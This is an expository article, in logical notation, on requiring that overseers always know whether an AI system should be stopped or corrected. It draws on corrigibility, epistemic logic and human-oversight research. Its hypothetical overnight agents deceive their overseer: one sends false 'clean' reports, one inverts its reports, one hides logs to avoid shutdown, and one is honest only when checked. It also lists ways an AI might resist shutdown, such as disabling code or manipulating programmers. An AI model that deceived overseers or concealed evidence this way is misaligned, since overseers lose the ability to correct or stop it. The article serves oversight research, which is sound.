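# Requiring That Overseers Always Know Whether an AI System Should Be Stopped or Corrected

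## Being able to stop an AI system and knowing when to stop it

In human oversight of an AI system, an overseer watches the system at work and has the authority to stop or correct it. The overseer may be a person, a team or a monitoring program. Oversight requires a working control, which researchers usually picture as a shutdown button, and an overseer who can tell when to use it. An AI system can take away the overseer's ability to tell without disabling the button. For example, if the overseer learns about the system's conduct only from reports that the system writes, and those reports are always reassuring, the overseer will never see a reason to press the button.

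*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced that word for an AI system's cooperation with correction, lists ways a sufficiently capable system might avoid being shut down. It might disable its shutdown code, physically keep people from the button, build new agents that have no button, or psychologically manipulate its programmers into not pressing it. Only manipulation leaves all the shutdown machinery intact. Later statements of the problem don't always mention it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor force the use of the shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise pursue their objectives effectively. Deceiving the overseer arguably blocks the mechanism, but none of these conditions is about what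 the overseer knows.

The overseer-knowledge requirement is that the overseer know, at every moment of every possible history, whether to stop or correct the system. Stating this precisely takes some vocabulary from the logic of knowledge, which is easier to follow with an example.

### An agent that works overnight

An AI agent maintains a company's computers overnight. It is authorised to work on only some of them. Each morning the overseer, an engineer, receives a one-word report from the agent, either "clean" or "breach", and sees nothing else of what happened. She also has a switch that turns the agent off.

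Let w be the proposition that stopping or correcting the system is now warranted. People can reasonably disagree about when that is so. In this example, w means that the agent acted outside its authorised scope during the night just ended.

A truthful agent sends "breach" in the morning if it left its scope overnight and "clean" if it didn't. A second agent sends "clean" every morning, whatever it did.

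The set-up is a simplified version of how people already supervise such systems. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), supervision shifts mainly to before and after an agent acts, with the person planning and giving instructions beforehand and inspecting afterwards. Supervision then depends heavily on what the inspection can reveal.

### Runs, local states and knowledge

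Computer scientists first used these definitions to reason about networks of processors. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) applied them to people who supervise machines.

An agent's local state is everything available to it at a given time. For the engineer, this is the list of reports she has received so far. A global state combines the local states of the human (h), the automated system (a) and the environment (e), which covers everything else that matters. A run is one complete possible history. Formally, it is a function r that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m. A point (r, m) is a run together with a time. In the example, each point is a morning.

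Two points are indistinguishable to the engineer if her local state is the same at both. Moses and Shamo illustrate this with a car's warning light for low brake fluid. If the light may be faulty, a driver who sees it unlit cannot tell whether the car has enough fluid or the fluid is critically low and the light has failed.

The engineer knows a fact φ at a point, written K_h φ, if φ is true at every point that she cannot distinguish from that one. The actual point is always among these, so everything she knows is true. A lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge, because it is false at some point that she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

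With the truthful agent, w is false at every point where the latest report is "clean". The engineer therefore knows that the agent stayed within its scope when she reads "clean", and that it did not when she reads "breach". With the other agent, the morning after a breach looks the same to her as the morning after a night without one. Two points that look the same to the overseer, although w holds at only one of them, form a critical pair. K_h w and K_h ¬w are both false at each of these points, so even when the "clean" report is accurate, the engineer does not know that the agent stayed within its scope.

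B_h φ means that the overseer believes φ, whether or not φ is true. Moses and Shamo argue that the standard definition of knowledge suits people badly, partly because it implies that they know every logical consequence of what they know and partly because it doesn't allow them to be wrong. They add a notion of "bounded knowledge", which can be false and so serves here as a model of belief. It starts from what the interface displays, adds the conclusions a competent operator draws automatically, and then applies the operator's rules about the machine only once. Suppose that one of the engineer's rules is "if the report is 'clean', the agent stayed within its scope". The engineer reasons the same way about both agents, but the rule is sound only for the truthful one.

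| Agent | What happened in the night | Report | Engineer knows | Engineer believes | Switch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Stayed within scope | "clean" | ¬w | ¬w | yes |
| Truthful | Left its scope | "breach" | w | w | yes |
| Always "clean" | Stayed within scope | "clean" | neither w nor ¬w | ¬w | yes |
| Always "clean" | Left its scope | "clean" | neither w nor ¬w | ¬w (false) | yes |

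The bottom row is deception, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own actions.

All of this depends on which runs are possible, which depends partly on the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions and reports). K is also an outside analyst's judgement, so the engineer with the truthful agent counts as knowing even if she has never checked its honesty. If she might have either agent, the set of possible runs should include the histories of both, and a "clean" report no longer gives her knowledge. A "breach" report still does, because only the truthful agent sends it, and only after a real breach.

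### The ability to stop

The other half of the requirement comes from logics of strategic ability. The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off means that the overseer h has an action that guarantees the system is off at the next step (X), whatever anyone else does. Wang (2026) defines this one-step ability in *A Logic of Inability*. A group can ensure an outcome at a state if it has a joint action such that, for every combination of actions by everyone outside the group, the resulting state has that outcome. The overseer therefore needs a single action that works against every possible response, which is a stronger demand than having a suitable counter to each response.

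The engineer's switch meets this definition with either agent. She can press it on any morning, and the agent can do nothing to keep itself running. But as Wang notes, a group may be able to ensure something and still fail to choose the action that does it. So ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off is true every morning, even in a run where the second agent breaks its bounds night after night and the engineer never touches the switch.

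The definition also does not require the overseer to know which of her actions would work, a limit that Wang acknowledges. The formula would still be true if the stop command were one of a hundred unlabelled commands on a console.

### The combined requirement

What remains is "always". The temporal operator G says that a formula holds now and at every later point of the same run. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, use a box for the same idea. If a formula beginning with G holds at the start of every run, then what follows the G is an invariant, a property of every reachable point. The two halves together give

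G(⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off ∧ Kw_h w),

where Kw_h w, "the overseer knows whether w", abbreviates K_h w ∨ K_h ¬w.

The truthful agent satisfies the formula, while the agent that always reports "clean" violates it every morning. Neither conjunct implies the other. For example, if the truthful agent's switch were disconnected, the engineer would know whether to stop the agent but would be unable to stop it.

The word "always" makes the requirement strict. The truthful agent meets it partly because the example counts time in whole nights. If the example counted time in hours, several hours could pass between a breach and the morning report. The engineer wouldn't know about the breach during those hours, even with a perfectly honest agent, so the formula would fail unless she had a faster source of information.

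When the formula holds, a shutdown is guaranteed if we also assume that the overseer presses the switch whenever she knows w. If w is true at some point, the formula implies that she then knows either w or ¬w. She cannot know ¬w, because it is false. So she knows w and presses the switch, and the system is off at the next step. Without the assumption that she acts on her knowledge, we can conclude only that she knows w.

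### Corrigibility and the ban on deception

Soares and colleagues list four informal criteria for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. And it must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. The definition in the online encyclopaedia Arbital is more specific about deception, and comes close to requiring that overseers always know whether a system should be stopped or corrected. It says that a corrigible agent does not deceive its operators, especially about properties that might lead them to modify it.

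A ban on deception governs what the system attempts, while the knowledge requirement concerns what the overseer knows. An honest agent violates the requirement if its report gets lost on the way to the overseer. A lying agent may satisfy it if the overseer can learn the truth from tamper-proof logs.

The ban on deception is largely absent from Soares and colleagues' formal model. In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers are represented only by the probability that they press the button, given the agent's first action. To show how a badly balanced goal can go wrong, the paper considers an action that has a drawback for the agent but lowers this probability, such as deceiving the programmers or physically stopping them. The model treats these two examples alike because it can represent a lower chance of the button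 being pressed, but not a false belief held by the programmers.

The same paper contains an argument for looking at the overseer's knowledge directly. Soares and colleagues reject simply penalising deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of "deception". The knowledge requirement needs no such definition, since any route to a critical pair violates it. Soares and colleagues would probably still not be satisfied, because they want an agent with no incentive to run that search at all, and a requirement that identifies failures does not by itself produce one.

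### The four conditions of effective oversight

The other informal ancestor comes from research on human oversight as a job that people do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
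- Epistemic access: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation, so that she knows what to do and when.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she actually wants to reduce the risk.

The ability to stop the system roughly corresponds to causal power, and knowing whether w holds roughly corresponds to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues ask for more than Kw_h w, because their overseer must also understand which interventions exist and what each would do. This requirement addresses the case of the console with a hundred unlabelled commands. They also ask for less in one respect, since their overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation as long as she knows enough to achieve her aims, which is much easier to attain than certainty at every point.

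Nothing in the formula corresponds to self-control or fitting intentions, which the shutdown argument had to assume. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how overseers can lack them. Overseers may be too tired or intoxicated to do their job, someone may control their actions through threats, or an organisation may unknowingly hire a person who intends to sabotage the system's safety. In each case, the overseer can still have a working switch and know that w is true. Overseers can also fail for more ordinary reasons. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Many of them checked every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues argue that overseers must also stay motivated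 to use their understanding and control.

Being able to stop an AI system and knowing when to stop it are therefore more safely read as two requirements for effective oversight than as a definition of it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervention requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out.

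### Where the formula comes from

Neither Soares and colleagues nor Sterz and colleagues write their conditions as a formula of this kind, and the closest formal work lacks one part or another of the combined requirement. The requirement is best seen as a set of older ideas put together.

Logics that can express both ability and knowledge have existed for more than twenty years. In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (2003), van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge operators to a logic of strategic ability, so that a single formula could describe both what groups can bring about and what their members know. Their stated interest was in game-like systems of many agents. Engineers who design automatic controllers also took up a related question. *Do What You Know* (2021) recounts that Ricker and Rudie used the logic of knowledge in the 2000s to express what each of several supervisors must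 know to disable an event in the system they control.

Moses and Shamo come closest to the requirement that an overseer know when to stop a system. They write that a supervisor must "at all times know whether" the system's behaviour is acceptable. Their formal version requires that whenever the system is in a bad state, the supervisor's bounded knowledge includes that fact, and that this knowledge is never mistaken. Together these conditions imply knowing-whether in the standard sense. Bounded knowledge depends only on the supervisor's local state, so if it matches the facts everywhere, no two points that look alike to the supervisor can differ in whether the state is bad. However, their formal version has no logical operator for the ability to stop the system, and the machines they had in mind did not choose what to report.

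*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines "shutdown instructability", the closest concept to this requirement in work on AI systems. An AI system has this property if it shuts down whenever the human asks, if it ensures that the human is "vigilant", and if shutting it down never leaves the human worse off in expectation than a neutral baseline. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever stopping the system has a higher expected value than letting it continue, given the information she has.

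A human can be vigilant while knowing nothing about w, because vigilance concerns what she does with the information she has. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant without knowing anything, and someone who never requests it often is too. Suppose the agent that always reports "clean" leaves its scope on one night in a hundred and loses 10 units, while every other night brings a gain of 1 and shutdown brings 0. Letting it continue is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 units a night on average, so an engineer who leaves it running is vigilant by Carey and Everitt's definition. But she doesn't know on any morning whether w holds, including the one in a hundred when it does.

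## Logical definitions: how to state that overseers always know whether to intervene

Logicians have studied "knowing whether" separately from "knowing that". *Knowing Whether* (Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch, 2013) gives the example of a conference organiser who needs to know whether each invited participant will come. He can plan around a definite no as well as a definite yes. Similarly, the overseer-knowledge requirement puts no limit on how often w is true, as long as the overseer always knows whether it is.

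### Knowing whether and knowing that

Fan and colleagues define Kw_h w as true at a point if, for every pair of points that the overseer considers possible there, w has the same truth value at both. Fan (2019), in *Two variants of noncontingency operator*, presents this alongside the definition already given, K_h w ∨ K_h ¬w. The two are equivalent because if w has the same truth value at every pair of possible points, then it is either true at all of them or false at all of them.

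One law of the operator is Kw_h w ↔ Kw_h ¬w, so the requirement means the same thing whether designers write it about "should be stopped" or "may continue". Another law is K_h w ↔ w ∧ Kw_h w, which holds because only truths can be known. The earlier argument about pressing the switch relied on this second law.

The second law fails for attitudes that can be false. Fan and colleagues show this with two small models. In both, p is actually true and the agent considers only one situation possible. In that situation, p is true in one model and false in the other. No formula that uses Kw but not K can tell the models apart. If we read the operator as belief, one of these agents is right about p and the other is wrong. Wang (2016) points out in *Beyond knowing that*, a survey of such operators, that the formula then means only that the agent is opinionated. An engineer who trusts the agent that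 always reports "clean" is opinionated about w every morning, so a requirement built on belief would be worthless. Ordinary language offers some protection against this mistake, since we say that people "know whether" something is so but not that they "believe whether" it is.

Treating Kw as its own operator also keeps formulas short. Saying that an auditor knows whether the engineer knows whether w takes two operators with Kw. Written out with K, it takes six, and w appears four times. The saving is trivial for a single overseer and a single w, but every further layer of supervision doubles the number of copies of w. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) defines one language as exponentially more succinct than another only if even the shortest equivalents in the other language grow exponentially, so the length of this particular expansion isn't proof. Wang's survey credits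 van Ditmarsch and colleagues with proving that the language with Kw is more succinct.

### Why an alarm may not settle the question

Someone can know whether p, know whether "if p then q" is true, and still not know whether q. Fan and colleagues give a model in which p is false at both points the agent considers possible, so "if p then q" is true at both, but q is true at only one.

This matters for any overseer who relies on an alarm. Suppose the engineer's company treats any change to the agent's own login credentials as grounds for stopping it, and she learns each morning from a reliable monitor whether they have changed. On a morning when they haven't, she knows that the alarm condition is false and that it would have made stopping warranted. But she may still not know whether w is true, because stopping may be warranted for some other reason. Wang notes that the inference is valid for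 "if and only if", so an alarm that sounds in exactly the cases where stopping is warranted would let her know whether w is true.

Knowing whether also fails to distribute over "or". Suppose the agent maintains a payroll server and a mail server, and w is true if it damaged the payroll server (fault 1) or the mail server (fault 2). A truthful agent sends "breach" in either case, so the engineer knows every morning whether "fault 1 or fault 2" occurred. When she reads "clean", she knows that neither did, but when she reads "breach", she may not know which server is damaged.

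If she only has to shut the agent down, she doesn't need to know which fault occurred, because the same switch works after either. But suppose correcting the agent's work means restoring the damaged server from a backup, and restoring a healthy server would destroy a night of legitimate changes. After "breach", no single restoration is right at every point she considers possible. Knowing whether something went wrong is therefore enough for shutdown but may not be enough for correction.

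One more truthful answer would tell the engineer whether the payroll server was damaged. By an axiom in Fan and colleagues' proof system, anyone who knows whether χ → φ and whether ¬χ → φ also knows whether φ. Wang illustrates it with a student who finds out whether he passed an exam by asking his teacher two indirect questions that also concern a classmate. The engineer already knows from the morning report whether at least one fault occurred. She could ask, "If the mail server was damaged, was the payroll server damaged too?" The payroll server was damaged if and only if the answer is yes and the report shows at least one fault. If at most one fault can occur in a night, she also learns whether the mail server was damaged.

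### The requirement holds exactly when there is no critical pair

The claim is that G Kw_h w holds at the start of every possible run if and only if there is no critical pair. A critical pair is two possible points that look the same to the overseer, with w true at one and false at the other.

Suppose first that there is a critical pair. At both points, the overseer knows neither w nor ¬w, so Kw_h w is false. Each point lies on some possible run, so G Kw_h w is false at the start of that run.

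Now suppose that G Kw_h w fails at the start of some run. Then Kw_h w is false at some point x on it. Because K_h w is false at x, some point y has the same local state as x and w is false there. Because K_h ¬w is false at x, some point z has the same local state as x and w is true there. Since y and z both share the overseer's local state at x, they share it with each other, and so they form a critical pair. ∎

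The two points can lie on different runs and at different times. An analyst can show that the requirement fails by finding two histories that end with the overseer seeing the same thing, one in which she should intervene and one in which she shouldn't. Showing that the requirement holds is usually much harder, because the analyst has to rule out every such pair.

If there is no critical pair, the overseer's local state determines w, so a table could in principle list the correct verdict for every local state she might be in. The requirement is met if such a table exists, whether or not the overseer has it.

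### When correct beliefs amount to knowledge

Beliefs that are always right can amount to knowledge in the sense of K. Suppose the overseer's belief about w depends only on her local state, so that she reaches the same verdict whenever she has the same information. Suppose also that at every reachable point she believes w if w is true, believes ¬w if w is false, and never believes both. Then at every reachable point B_h w is equivalent to K_h w, and B_h ¬w is equivalent to K_h ¬w.

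To see why, suppose she believes w at a point x, and let y be any point with the same local state. Her belief depends only on that state, so she also believes w at y. Her beliefs are correct at every reachable point, so w is true at y. As y could be any such point, she knows w at x. In the other direction, suppose she knows w at x. Then w is true at x, and by assumption she believes it there. The argument for ¬w is the same. ∎

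An overseer who never believes anything false may still not always know whether w. All her beliefs are knowledge, but she may sometimes suspend judgement about w, and then she doesn't know whether it is true.

Philosophers often require more than reliable truth before they call a belief knowledge, such as a good reason for it, which the proof doesn't supply. The proof establishes knowledge only relative to a set of runs. If the analyst leaves out the runs in which the overseer would have been wrong, the overseer's beliefs will still count as knowledge under the formal definition. Any claim that the requirement holds therefore depends heavily on which runs the analyst includes.

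### An agent that inverts its reports

A third overnight agent sends "clean" after every breach and "breach" after every night within its scope. If this is the only policy the agent could have, w is true at every point where the latest report is "clean" and false wherever it is "breach". Then there is no critical pair, so Kw_h w holds every morning and the agent satisfies the requirement.

But the engineer trusts the reports, so she believes that the agent stayed within its scope when she reads "clean" and that it didn't when she reads "breach". She is wrong both times. After a real breach, K_h w and B_h ¬w are both true, which means she "knows" that she should stop the agent but believes that she shouldn't. In the ordinary sense of "know", this would be close to a contradiction. It is possible here because K describes what follows from her local state and the set of possible runs, and she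 hasn't drawn that conclusion.

Suppose instead that she might have either the truthful agent or the inverting one, and that either could breach its scope on any night. A "clean" report could then follow a quiet night with the truthful agent or a breach by the inverting agent, so every morning belongs to a critical pair. Keeping all the old reports doesn't help her, because whatever reports the truthful agent sends, the inverting agent would send the same ones if each quiet night had been a breach and each breach a quiet night.

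If someone told her which agent she had, she could determine w from each report. With the inverting agent, she lacks only the rule for reading its reports, but the agent that always sends "clean" reveals nothing about the night even to someone who knows its policy.

| Policies the agent might have | Knows whether w? | Trusting engineer's belief | Could she work out w if told the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
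| Truthful only | yes | always right | yes |
| Inverting only | yes | always wrong | yes |
| Truthful or inverting | no | right only with the truthful agent | yes |
| Always "clean" only | no | right only after a night within scope | no |

### Knowledge given the policy

Ordinary epistemic logic cannot express the last column, because K_h depends only on the overseer's local state. Huang and van der Meyden built their epistemic strategy logic for this purpose. They make each agent i's strategy a component σ(i) of the global state and keep it fixed throughout each run. Their operator D_G φ means that φ is true at every point that agrees with the current point on all the components in G. So D_{h,σ(a)} w means that w follows from the overseer's local state and the AI system's policy.

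Their example comes from computer security. A program encrypts a one-bit secret with a one-bit key and sends the result over a public channel. If it always combines the secret with the key by exclusive-or (which gives 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match), an eavesdropper learns nothing about the secret. If it instead combines the secret with the key when the key is 0 and with the key's opposite when the key is 1, it always combines the secret with 0, so the bit on the channel equals the secret. When this leaky strategy is the only possible one, the eavesdropper knows the secret as soon as the message appears. When every strategy is possible, she never knows it, although she could deduce it if she knew that the program was using the leaky strategy. The engineer with the inverting agent is in the same position as the eavesdropper, except that we want the engineer to succeed.

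The same logic can express an even worse situation for an overseer. Huang and van der Meyden translate into it a security property called nondeducibility on strategies, which holds when everything one party might see is compatible with every strategy the other might use. Security engineers want this property because it keeps an attacker from learning anything about the strategy in use. In the "truthful or inverting" system, it holds between the agent and its overseer, so she could not learn which policy produced the reports, however many she read.

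We can now separate three versions of the requirement:

- **Belief:** G((w → B_h w) ∧ (¬w → B_h ¬w)). The overseer's actual belief about w is always correct.
- **Knowledge:** G Kw_h w. Her local state always settles w.
- **Knowledge given the policy:** G(D_{h,σ(a)} w ∨ D_{h,σ(a)} ¬w). Her local state and the system's policy together always settle w.

If the overseer's beliefs are consistent and depend only on her local state, the belief version implies the knowledge version, by the proof above. The knowledge version implies the policy-given version, because also fixing the policy can only shrink the set of points she has to consider. Neither converse holds. The inverting agent on its own satisfies the knowledge version but violates the belief version, and the "truthful or inverting" system satisfies only the policy-given version.

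The belief version matters most for oversight in practice, because people act on what they believe. The policy-given version is still useful for diagnosing failures. If it fails, the reports don't contain the information the overseer needs, and training her won't help. If it holds but the knowledge version fails, the problem is that she doesn't know the AI system's policy. Huang and van der Meyden's logic can also express that one agent knows which strategy another is using. If the overseer knows the AI system's policy in this sense at every point, the knowledge version and the policy-given version coincide.

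The instruction "stop the agent exactly when you know that stopping is warranted" also depends implicitly on policies. Computer scientists call such an instruction a knowledge-based program. Huang and van der Meyden explain that nobody can execute one directly, because what agents know depends on which runs are possible, which depends on what the agents do. Someone has to propose a concrete rule, work out the runs it produces, and check that the rule agrees with the instruction at every point of those runs. Several rules may pass this check, or none. The engineer should press the switch when she reads "breach" if she has the truthful agent, and when she reads "clean" if she has the inverting agent. If she might have either, she never knows w, so following the instruction means never pressing the switch.

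### What the overseer remembers

An overseer's knowledge also depends on how much of the past her local state contains. The observational reading includes only what she observes now, while the perfect-recall reading includes everything she has observed and done so far. Huang and van der Meyden mostly use the observational reading, partly because automatic checking is impossible in general with perfect recall. However, they consider perfect recall the better model of an attacker in security.

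Suppose the company decides that stopping is warranted only after breaches on two nights in a row. With a truthful agent, an engineer who has the full list of reports always knows whether w, but a colleague who sees only today's "breach" doesn't. If the requirement already holds and the set of runs stays fixed, adding memory can't make it fail, because memory only separates points that used to look the same to the overseer. Memory can't recover information that never reached the overseer or reduce detection delays.

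Whether a single check is worth making can also depend on memory. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether she has the truthful or the inverting agent, and one day she compares a report with a tamper-proof log of the night before. If the report was "clean" and the log shows a breach, she learns that she has the inverting agent. With perfect recall, she then knows whether w on every later morning, but if her local state holds only the current report, by the next day she no longer knows which agent she has. A team that changes shifts without passing on its notes could lose the result of a check in the same way.

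The check works because Huang and van der Meyden's agents pick a strategy at the start of a run and keep to it. But a strategy can be conditional. If the agent's strategy might be to report honestly on nights when the engineer will check and invert its reports on all other nights, she can infer very little about the other reports from one honest report.

### Knowing that a correction exists and knowing which one to use

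When a "breach" report doesn't say which server is damaged, the engineer knows that some restoration would repair the fault, but not which one. Philosophers call the knowledge she has *de dicto* and the knowledge she lacks *de re*. Wang's survey gives the standard contrast between K∃x, knowing that someone committed a murder, and ∃xK, knowing who did it.

Van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge (2011), in *Knowledge and Control*, describe a minimal case. An agent controls the variable p and can see it, but cannot see q. She wants p and q to have different values. She knows that one of her two settings for p will work, but she doesn't know which. They trace the problem to Moore's work in the 1970s on what an agent needs to know in order to act, with the example of a person who can open a safe only if she knows the combination.

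The difficulty became well known through alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), van der Hoek and Wooldridge's logic of knowledge and strategic ability. In the original ATEL, agents choose actions as if they could see the full state, even when the knowledge operators represent them as partly ignorant. Huang and van der Meyden agree with critics who proposed restricting the logic to uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that look the same to the agent. If the engineer's local state is the same after one "breach" as after another, a uniform strategy can't have her restore the payroll server the first time and the mail server the second.

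This restriction is not sufficient by itself. The formula K_h⟨⟨h⟩⟩X fixed, "the overseer knows that she can ensure that the fault is fixed at the next step", only requires that each point she considers possible have a working strategy, and these strategies may differ even if each is uniform. For her knowledge to be usable, one strategy must work at all of those points. Jamroga and van der Hoek introduced an operator for this, and Huang and van der Meyden show that their logic can express it by first choosing a strategy for the overseer and then determining what follows from her local state and that strategy.

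Changing the order is not enough by itself either, as a game in Belardinelli's *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) shows. Player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, then B chooses 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. B knows that she has a winning move but does not know which move it is. Belardinelli writes "B knows that there is a winning move" and "there is a move that B knows will win" as two formulas, and intends only the first to be true. But his formal definition lets a strategy depend on the whole state, including A's secret choice. "Play the opposite of A's number" therefore counts as one strategy, and it wins in every state B considers possible, so both formulas are true. Making only the first true requires uniform strategies as well as the right order.

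For an overseer who must correct the system and not only stop it, the requirement should therefore be that whenever w is true, there is one uniform strategy that she knows will fix the fault. She needs to tell two faults apart only when no single correction works for both. If restoring both servers were harmless, for example, she could repair either fault that way without investigating which had occurred.

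It also matters how the engineer identifies the correction. Hintikka, who founded much of this field, argued that an answer to a "who" question must identify the person in a way the questioner can use. As Wang recounts, being told that the first speaker gave the first speech may tell us nothing. Similarly, an engineer told to "apply whichever restoration fits the fault" may learn nothing about which restoration to apply.

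For shutdown, all of this usually holds automatically, because one clearly marked switch works at every point. The console with a hundred unlabelled stop commands is the exception. If command 37 stops the agent in every possible run, then formally the overseer knows that command 37 works, even though nobody has told her. To represent her ignorance, the analyst has to include runs in which other commands work instead. The overseer then still knows that some command will stop the agent, but not which one.

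## Conceptual analysis: when shutdown or correction is warranted

In the examples so far, w has meant that the overnight agent left its authorised scope. This kept the examples simple, but people can reasonably want to stop an agent that has broken no rule, or to keep one running after a trivial breach. There are at least six candidates for what "warranted" could mean:

- **Scope:** the system has broken a written specification or gone beyond its authorised scope.
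- **Information:** given what the overseer knows, people can expect to be worse off if the system continues than if it stops.
- **Facts:** the same comparison, made with all the relevant facts.
- **Reflection:** the overseers would choose to stop the system if they were well informed and had thought it over.
- **Request:** someone with legitimate authority has asked for the system to stop.
- **Values:** the system has bad values.

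An overseer may find w easy to know under one definition and impossible under another. The table compares the definitions on four points: whether w depends on the AI system's values, whether past events settle it, how the system could change it, and whether the overseer-knowledge requirement becomes trivial, meaning every system satisfies it.

| Definition | Depends on the AI's values? | Do past events settle it? | How could the AI change it? | Is the requirement trivial? |
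|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | no | yes, if the rules cover only conduct | by its conduct, or by getting its scope widened | no |
| Information | only through its expected behaviour | yes, for a fixed policy | by hiding evidence | yes, for a fixed policy |
| Facts | only through its future behaviour | not always | by making itself more valuable | no |
| Reflection | only if the overseers would care about them | not always | by changing what the overseers want | no |
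| Request | no | yes | by influencing whoever makes the request | yes, if the overseer makes it |
| Values | yes | no | by changing its own values | no, but behaviour alone may never reveal w |

### Breach of a written specification

The scope definition has practical advantages. Someone can write the rules in advance, and overseers can then check a complete log of the agent's actions to see whether it broke them, without knowing what it wants or predicting what it will do next. AI companies already write specifications that could serve this purpose. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, including staying within bounds and controlling side effects. A model can breach such a specification by obeying an instruction, because it should follow users and developers except when a request falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

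But no specification covers everything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* discusses instructions that leave details open, especially for agents that must fill them in themselves. Suppose someone tells the overnight agent to free up disk space, and it deletes old backups. If the rules don't mention backups, w may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and better monitoring won't help the engineer decide. The company could treat everything it hasn't expressly permitted as a breach. That would settle more cases, but the engineer would often have to stop the agent over something harmless.

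Rules also go out of date. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, notes that people's preferences may change after they build an agent, and that a shutdown button would let them replace agents that still serve their old preferences. An agent that follows outdated rules isn't breaching them, so the scope definition gives no reason to stop it. The agent may also influence the rules, for example by persuading a manager to widen its permissions, which would authorise conduct that was previously a breach.

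### What the overseer's information justifies

Carey and Everitt tie shutdown to the human's utility, U, instead of to rules. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some people value these conversations and others don't, so the same conversation may warrant stopping the chatbot for one user but not for another, a difference that a list of forbidden acts would miss.

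Their vigilance condition is

E[U | x] < E[U_off | x] ⟹ the human requests shutdown,

where x is the information the human has and U_off is what her utility would be if the system shut down. The information definition takes the left-hand side as the meaning of w. A vigilant human is then someone who requests shutdown whenever w is true.

Suppose that every morning the engineer decides whether the agent may run for another day. With probability 0.1, running it that day will cause harm with a utility of −5. Otherwise its work is worth +1, and a day with the agent off is worth 0. The agent's logs show which days will be harmful. If she can't see the logs, she has to treat every day alike:

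- Letting the agent run every day is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4 a day on average.
- Stopping it on harmful days only, which requires the logs, is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = +0.9.

An engineer without the logs rightly lets the agent run, since running it is worth +0.4 and switching it off is worth 0. By the information definition, w is true one day in ten if she can see the logs and never true if she can't. An agent that hides its logs therefore makes w false on the harmful days. Its conduct is no better, and people lose 0.5 a day on average, but it now has a lower standard to meet. Hiding the logs would stop working if the probability of harm rose above 1/6, because running the agent without them would then be worth less than 0 and she should switch it off every day.

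Carey and Everitt claim that an agent cannot withhold information to avoid shutdown if it ensures vigilance and people can always shut it down without loss. The example suggests that this claim is too strong. Shutdown never leaves people below the neutral level, and the engineer without the logs is vigilant, yet the agent avoids shutdown one day in ten by hiding the logs. Carey and Everitt prove that if the agent also obeys shutdown requests, people do at least as well on average as the neutral level. The +0.4 in the example is consistent with that result.

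*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates the vigilance condition as keeping a human informed enough to request shutdown when it would be beneficial. Read literally, this is stronger, because shutdown would be beneficial on a harmful day, and an engineer who can't see the logs isn't informed enough to request it then.

The information definition can also make the overseer-knowledge requirement trivial. If the agent's policy and the probability of each run are fixed, both expected utilities depend only on x, the information in the overseer's local state. Two points that look the same to her have the same x, so w has the same truth value at both, and there can't be a critical pair. Every agent therefore satisfies the requirement, including the one that always reports "clean".

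The argument needs a fixed policy because Carey and Everitt calculate the expectation from the agent's actual policy, which the overseer may not know. Suppose that the engineer might have either the truthful agent or the inverting one, and that the harmful days are exactly those that follow a breach. After a "clean" report, a day is worth +1 with the truthful agent and −5 with the inverting one. Her information is the same in both cases but w differs, so the requirement fails.

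If we instead average over the policies she might be facing, w again depends only on her information, so the requirement is trivial. For example, if the two agents are equally likely, the probability of harm on the first morning is 0.1 after either report, and she should let the agent run.

### What all the facts justify

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about the word "wrong". *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recounts three senses that Derek Parfit distinguished. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming the person's beliefs about those facts were true. The evidence-relative sense instead uses the beliefs that the available evidence gives the person decisive reasons to hold.

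When the engineer trusts a false "clean" report and leaves the agent running, she acts wrongly in the fact-relative sense but not in the belief-relative sense. Whether she acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense depends on what evidence counts as available to her. A log she could have opened may count, but one the agent deleted presumably doesn't. Kiesewetter's *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* lists Frank Jackson among the defenders of the belief-relative view and Michael Zimmerman among the defenders of the evidence-relative view.

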